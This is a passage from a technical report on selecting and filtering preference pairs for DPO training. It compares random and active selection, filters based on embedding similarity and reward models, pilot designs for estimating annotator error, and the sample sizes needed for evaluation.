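Zhang et al. and Lin et al. both used random subsets as a baseline, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* is the fullest test of random selection as a serious competitor. In it, Oh et al. compared random with active selection, giving both the same prompts to choose from, the same number of labels and 625 steps of online DPO, and ran each with three random seeds. The active strategy picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and, from these, the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap.

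For DPO, that gap equals PD up to the factor β. PD doesn't depend on a pair's label, so a developer with a partly trained model can compute it on new, unlabelled pairs. Testing the active strategy is therefore close to testing PD as a way of choosing which pairs to label.

The table gives win rates on harmlessness against the model before DPO. In each row, one judge supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Beaver, DeBERTa and Skywork are reward models.

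| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B, random / active | Qwen3 1.7B, random / active | Gemma 2B, random / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

Each strategy leads in six of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-5-mini, probably the most capable judge here, random choice leads for all three models, by 3 to 19 points.

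The three largest leads for active selection over random selection come from settings where random selection sometimes severely degraded the model. With Gemma and Beaver, for example, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across seeds, but barely changed under active selection. Active selection may protect fragile models from occasional severe failures, which is useful but different from improving the model more with each label.

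Win rates can also rise while a model gets worse. In one Gemma run with Beaver as the judge, the average answer was initially 206 characters long, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. DeBERTa was similarly unreliable as a judge, since Qwen with random choice reached a 97.9% win rate while losing 5.3 points on the benchmarks. Morimura and colleagues used the same DeBERTa model to measure true quality, so their GPT-4o win rates deserve more trust than their reward scores.

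These results weaken the case for using PD to select pairs before labelling, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters, the largest that Oh and colleagues trained. They provide less evidence about similarity. Models supplied the labels, so the experiment could not have shown any advantage that comes from sparing human annotators the hard comparisons.

### What published training recipes do

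Recent open recipes often avoid human comparisons. For Olmo 3 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took many chosen responses from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the matching rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion. This method labels each pair by model size, on the assumption that the larger model nearly always answers better. For the chat version, the institute added pairs ranked by a language model and, in conversational data, limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens. Hugging Face built reasoning pairs for SmolLM3 (2025) from the same two Qwen3 models.

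This design makes near-ties rare without measuring similarity, but the trained model may learn irrelevant differences in style between a strong model and a weak one, a risk Huang and Goyal described. The limit on length removes one of those differences.

UltraMix takes the other common approach, pooling existing datasets and filtering them with model scores. It removes repeated prompts by exact matching and keeps the version whose chosen response scored highest. It also suggests that HelpSteer may contain many near-identical responses, because its reward gaps cluster around zero. Small gaps are weak evidence of this, since two very different answers can be equally good. Comparing the responses' embeddings would have been a quick way to check.

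None of these three recipes describes selecting pairs by the embedding similarity of their responses. That may only be because the method is meant to reduce spending on human labels, and these developers now buy few. It is harder to tell what commercial laboratories do, because most do not publish their preference data.

### Combining the methods

A similarity filter can run before labelling and most of the alternatives run afterwards, so a project can use both. The best method to combine with it is probably the reward-model check, because the filter removes similar pairs, which annotators may find hard to compare, and the reward model can then find reversed labels among the distant pairs that remain. Confidence ratings are also worth collecting because they take little extra effort.

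Filtered DPO should also combine well, because distant pairs can include a bad chosen response. Jinnai worked on both AEPO and filtered DPO, but neither paper tests the two methods together. PD is likely to add less, since it mostly targets near-ties and the similarity filter will already have removed some of them.

Every added filter shrinks the dataset. If the similarity filter keeps half the pairs, reward-model agreement keeps three quarters of those, and PD keeps 60% of what remains, the final dataset has about 23% of the original pairs.

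None of the studies described here compares the similarity filter in *REAL* with any of these alternatives on the same pairs, labels and training budget. The closest comparison is the MixDPO experiment, where sorting by embedding distance did worse than sorting by ratings, but MixDPO keeps the difficult pairs. Win rates from different papers can't be compared directly either. Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 80% on HH-RLHF helpfulness after training on distant pairs and 79% after training on pairs with a large PD, but the first figure is against the fine-tuned model's answers and the second is against the dataset's chosen responses.

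| Method | What it needs | Usable before labelling? | Extra cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | an embedding model | yes | one pass over the responses | near-ties between similar texts | reversed labels and disputes on distant pairs |
| Majority vote | several annotators per pair | no | two or more labels per pair | individual slips | near-ties, errors that annotators share |
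| Confidence ratings | a rating scale | no | almost none | near-ties that annotators notice | confident mistakes |
| Preference Difference | a reward model or DPO model trained on similar data | yes, if earlier labels exist | a training run and a scoring pass | near-ties in quality, even between different texts | labels that the model strongly contradicts |
| Reward-model disagreement | a good independent reward model | no | one scoring pass | reversed labels | errors that the reward model shares |
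| Proxy models | a labelled dataset | no | one or more training runs | labels that conflict with the rest of the data | systematic errors |
| Filtered DPO | a reward model | no | a new response per prompt in every epoch | poor chosen responses, some reversed labels | near-ties between good responses |
| Flipping-aware DPO | a modified loss and a small regression | no | very little | errors that follow length, probability or margin | errors that those features do not predict |
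| Random selection | nothing | yes | none | none | all of them |

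## Testing the filter on a new dataset

The published experiments do not show how strongly label errors depend on similarity when the dataset, annotators and embedding model are different. A developer can measure this with about 2,000 labels before spending the rest of the budget.

### A pilot with two annotators

1. Embed every response without its prompt and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. Set aside pairs that tests or specialists can check, such as code and dosages.
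2. Sort the remaining pairs by similarity and divide them into five equal bands.
3. Draw 200 pairs at random from each band.
4. Have two people label each pair separately, choosing response A, response B or "no difference". Anyone who answers "no difference" then says which response they would pick if they had to.
5. For each band, plot how often the two people's final picks agree against the band's average similarity. Plot the share of "no difference" answers as well.

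If the pool has several responses per prompt, it is better to use the same prompts for both similarity bands, labelling the closest and the most distant pair of responses to each. A difference in agreement between the bands then can't come from one band having harder prompts.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of labelling a prompt at $0.10 to $1, so the pilot costs $200 to $2,000. Labelling long answers that need expert judgement is far more expensive. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid experts about $31 an hour, and ranking three research reports took them 45 to 50 minutes, or roughly $25 per ranking. A project with similar labelling costs can afford only a much smaller pilot.

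People differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those with higher rates agreed less with the consensus. Every annotator should therefore get pairs from all five bands in mixed order. Otherwise a difference in annotators' habits could look like an effect of similarity.

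Leaving out ties makes close pairs look easier than they are. Suppose 200 close pairs produce 90 matching choices, 40 opposite choices and 70 pairs on which at least one person saw no difference. Agreement is 69% without the ties. If people who saw no difference would guess when made to choose, agreement on all 200 pairs would be about 62.5%. The follow-up question in step 4 measures this directly.

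A few extra pairs can check the annotators. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of responses. It included pairs of identical responses and repeated other pairs later in reversed order. All 16 first-round ratings of identical pairs were correct, but people gave the same overall rating in only 16 of 24 repeats. In a preference pilot, annotators should answer "no difference" for identical responses. Repeated pairs help distinguish near-ties from pairs on which annotators have firm but opposing preferences.

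Asking annotators to rate how strong each preference is would also be worthwhile. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. But the rating takes little effort, and the pilot can then test whether similarity predicts disagreement better than the annotators' own ratings.

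With 200 pairs per band, the difference in agreement between two bands has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Smaller pilots detect only very large effects. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested a filter based on language-model votes by giving four annotators 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. The annotators reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.027), but a gap half as large would not have been significant with that many pairs.

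If agreement is about the same in every band, similarity doesn't predict ambiguity in this dataset, and the developer should choose pairs at random. If agreement drops only in the closest band, skipping that band is enough. If it also drops in the most distant band, which could contain more garbled answers and value disputes, the best pairs to label are in the middle bands.

### Turning agreement into label error

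The earlier formula for agreement between two annotators who err independently at the same rate e simplifies to

A = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement | Label error rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 63% | 25% |
| 55% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |

When agreement is near 50%, a small change in it makes a large difference to the estimated error rate. If annotators agree on 109 of 200 close pairs, the estimated error rate is 35%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 50%.

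The formula also gives the wrong answer when mistakes are not independent. Suppose half the pairs in a band are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half are so unclear that people choose at random. Two people agree on 75% of the pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of 15%, but the true rate is 25%. Dividing the pool into bands reduces this problem only if difficulty varies less within bands than between them.

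Shared mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose both annotators make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, such as preferring a reply with dead links, and each errs independently on 15% of the rest. They agree on 77% of pairs, which would imply an error rate of 13% if all their errors were independent, but the true rate is nearly 24%. A specialist can look for such mistakes by reviewing about 50 pairs from each band, including pairs on which the annotators agreed.

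Shared mistakes are a particular danger when language models replace the annotators. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was close to 80% among three PhD students and above 90% among language models. The formula would give error rates of about 11% for the students and under 6% for the models. But the models may agree more often just because they have similar biases, so two models are a poor substitute for two people in this pilot.

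*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats a label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. On that reading, where people really disagree, e is the share of people who hold the minority view rather than a rate of mistakes.

### Buying labels and discarding them

Squaring the signal-to-scatter ratio √n × (1 − 2e) gives a measure of useful signal that grows in proportion to the number of labels:

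n(1 − 2e)²

*Provably Robust DPO* supports this form. For a simplified class of models and a loss corrected for label noise, it proves that the error in the trained model's parameters is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of preference pairs and e is the rate at which labels are flipped. The proof assumes that the flips are random and that e is known and the same for every pair.

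Under the independence assumption, the signal per label, (1 − 2e)², equals 2A − 1, so it can be calculated from the pilot's agreement rate, A, without first estimating e. Agreement of 74.5% gives a signal of 0.49 per label, and agreement of 54.5% gives 0.09.

Suppose the pilot finds these two agreement rates, which correspond to error rates of 15% among the distant half of the pairs and 35% among the close half. A random selection then has 25% errors. A developer who can afford n labels gets a signal of 0.49n from distant pairs and 0.25n from random ones. Choosing distant pairs is clearly better here, since labelling about n/2 of them would match the signal from n random pairs.

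However, the filter brings no gain if the developer has already bought labels for n randomly selected pairs. Discarding the half with the most similar responses leaves n/2 labels and a signal of 0.49 × n/2, or 0.245n, while keeping every pair gives 0.25n.

The developer can do better than either option by keeping every label but multiplying the loss on close pairs by a weight below 1. The best weight is the ratio of the two values of 1 − 2e, here 0.3/0.7 or about 0.43, which raises the signal to 0.29n. The flipping-aware loss of Xu and colleagues applies a similar idea pair by pair.

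| Error on close pairs | Buy n distant labels | Buy n random labels, or keep all n | Discard the close half of n | Keep all n, weight the close half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.49n | 0.36n | 0.245n | 0.37n |
| 35% | 0.49n | 0.25n | 0.245n | 0.29n |
| 45% | 0.49n | 0.16n | 0.245n | 0.25n |

If 15% of the labels on distant pairs are wrong, discarding the close half of the dataset beats keeping every pair at full weight only when more than about 35.5% of the close pairs' labels are wrong. Even then, giving the close pairs less weight works slightly better than discarding them, as long as fewer than half of their labels are wrong.

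These illustrative figures assume that gradient noise is equal across pairs and that every pair would be equally informative with a perfect label. Near-duplicates often have smaller gradients, so ordinary DPO may already give them less weight, which would make discarding them less useful. Close pairs can also teach fine distinctions or cause likelihood displacement, and the formula includes neither effect. Comparing models trained with and without the filter can test whether to use it.

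### Comparing the trained models

The comparison needs different controls for the two decisions.

| Training data | Number of pairs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distant half | N | the filter |
| Random half | N | whether the filter beats chance at equal labelling cost |
| All pairs | 2N | whether discarding labels is worthwhile |
| All pairs, close ones weighted down | 2N | whether weighting beats discarding |

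All runs should start from the same reference model, and the developer should try the same few learning rates on each dataset. Close pairs tend to produce smaller steps, so a single learning rate may suit the distant half better than the other datasets. One pass over all the pairs also takes twice as many updates as one pass over half of them. Also training on each half for two passes would show whether the full dataset gives better results only because of longer training.

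Each comparison needs several random seeds, with a new random half for each seed. In the harmlessness experiments by Oh and colleagues, the standard deviation of win rates across three seeds was 1 to 5 points with Skywork or GPT-5-mini as the judge. With the less reliable DeBERTa judge, it reached 39 points in one setting. If the standard deviation is 3 points, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power takes about seven runs per condition. Three runs per condition would detect it about a third of the time.

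The number of test prompts is a separate question. Suppose the model trained on random pairs wins 70% of comparisons against the reference model, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 75%. The usual formula for two proportions, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

This comes to about 1,250 prompts per arm. With the 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the chance of detecting such a rise would be about 12%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library for these calculations.

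Testing both models on the same prompts lowers the requirement, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some prompts are easier than others for both models, and taking the difference prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 625 shared prompts are enough. (Miller's worked example says that this correlation reduces the variance by a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

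Comparing the two trained models directly is cheaper still. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model that beats the reference 75% of the time should beat one that does so 70% of the time in about 56% of direct comparisons. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decisive judgements, meaning those that are not ties. With 80% power it becomes

n ≈ 1.96 / δ²

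where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. For a 56.25% win rate, that is about 500 decisive judgements.

Lee recommends estimating δ from a small trial of 30 to 100 judgements, but the estimate will be rough. A 56% win rate in 50 judgements has a standard error of 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50%. It is safer to calculate the sample size from the smallest gain that would justify using the filter. Lee stresses that failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equally good.

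An automatic judge adds its own errors. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a useful precaution, which is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and any other result counts as a tie.

Ties can greatly increase the number of prompts the test needs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of comparisons between similar answers were ties. If direct comparisons tied as often, getting 500 judgements that aren't ties would take about 1,500 prompts.

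All these sample sizes are minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Four kinds of training data also allow six comparisons, and each extra comparison makes it likelier that at least one will look significant by chance. The developer should name the main comparison in advance or correct for all six. When Chandrahas made this kind of correction to a published ranking of nine models, each tested on about 14,000 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

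Win rates alone are not enough, because the filter may weaken a skill that few test prompts require. The test set should include preference pairs from every similarity band, with careful labels on the close ones. If 35% of those labels were wrong, even a perfect model would appear to rank only 65% of the pairs correctly. The developer should report the share of pairs the model ranks correctly in each band. An average margin is less useful, because a few distant pairs with very large margins can dominate it.

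### Warning signs and what to do about them

| Warning sign | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost topics | each topic's share of the pairs before and after selection | choose the most distant pairs within each topic |
| Changed length gaps | how much the two responses differ in length, and how often the longer one wins | match responses by length, then rank the pairs again |
| Falling chosen-response probability | the average log probability of held-out chosen responses during training | read sampled answers, and change the training if they are worse |
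| Weaker results on fine distinctions | accuracy on close test pairs, compared with the random half | put back close pairs with reliable labels |

The developer can check topics and lengths before paying for any labels, but needs labels to check how often the longer response wins. Suppose short factual questions make up 20% of a pool of 20,000 pairs but only 8% of its distant half. The filter then keeps 800 of them, while a random half would contain about 2,000. Taking the most distant half within each topic restores the 2,000 but includes some closer pairs.

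Likelihood displacement can be benign, so the developer should check which responses have gained probability. Reading 100 sampled answers from before and after training would reveal obvious problems, such as fewer refusals of dangerous requests or the empty answers that Oh and colleagues found. If the answers are worse, the developer can lower the learning rate, add a loss term that raises the probability of the chosen response, or remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores. If the answers are not worse, removing more pairs may only waste labels.

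Testing fine distinctions on 400 close pairs gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the model trained on distant pairs does clearly worse on this test than the model trained on random pairs, the filter has removed useful data. The best pairs to restore are those whose labels can be checked. Where labels can't be checked, the developer can restore ordinary close pairs at a reduced weight and repeat the comparison.
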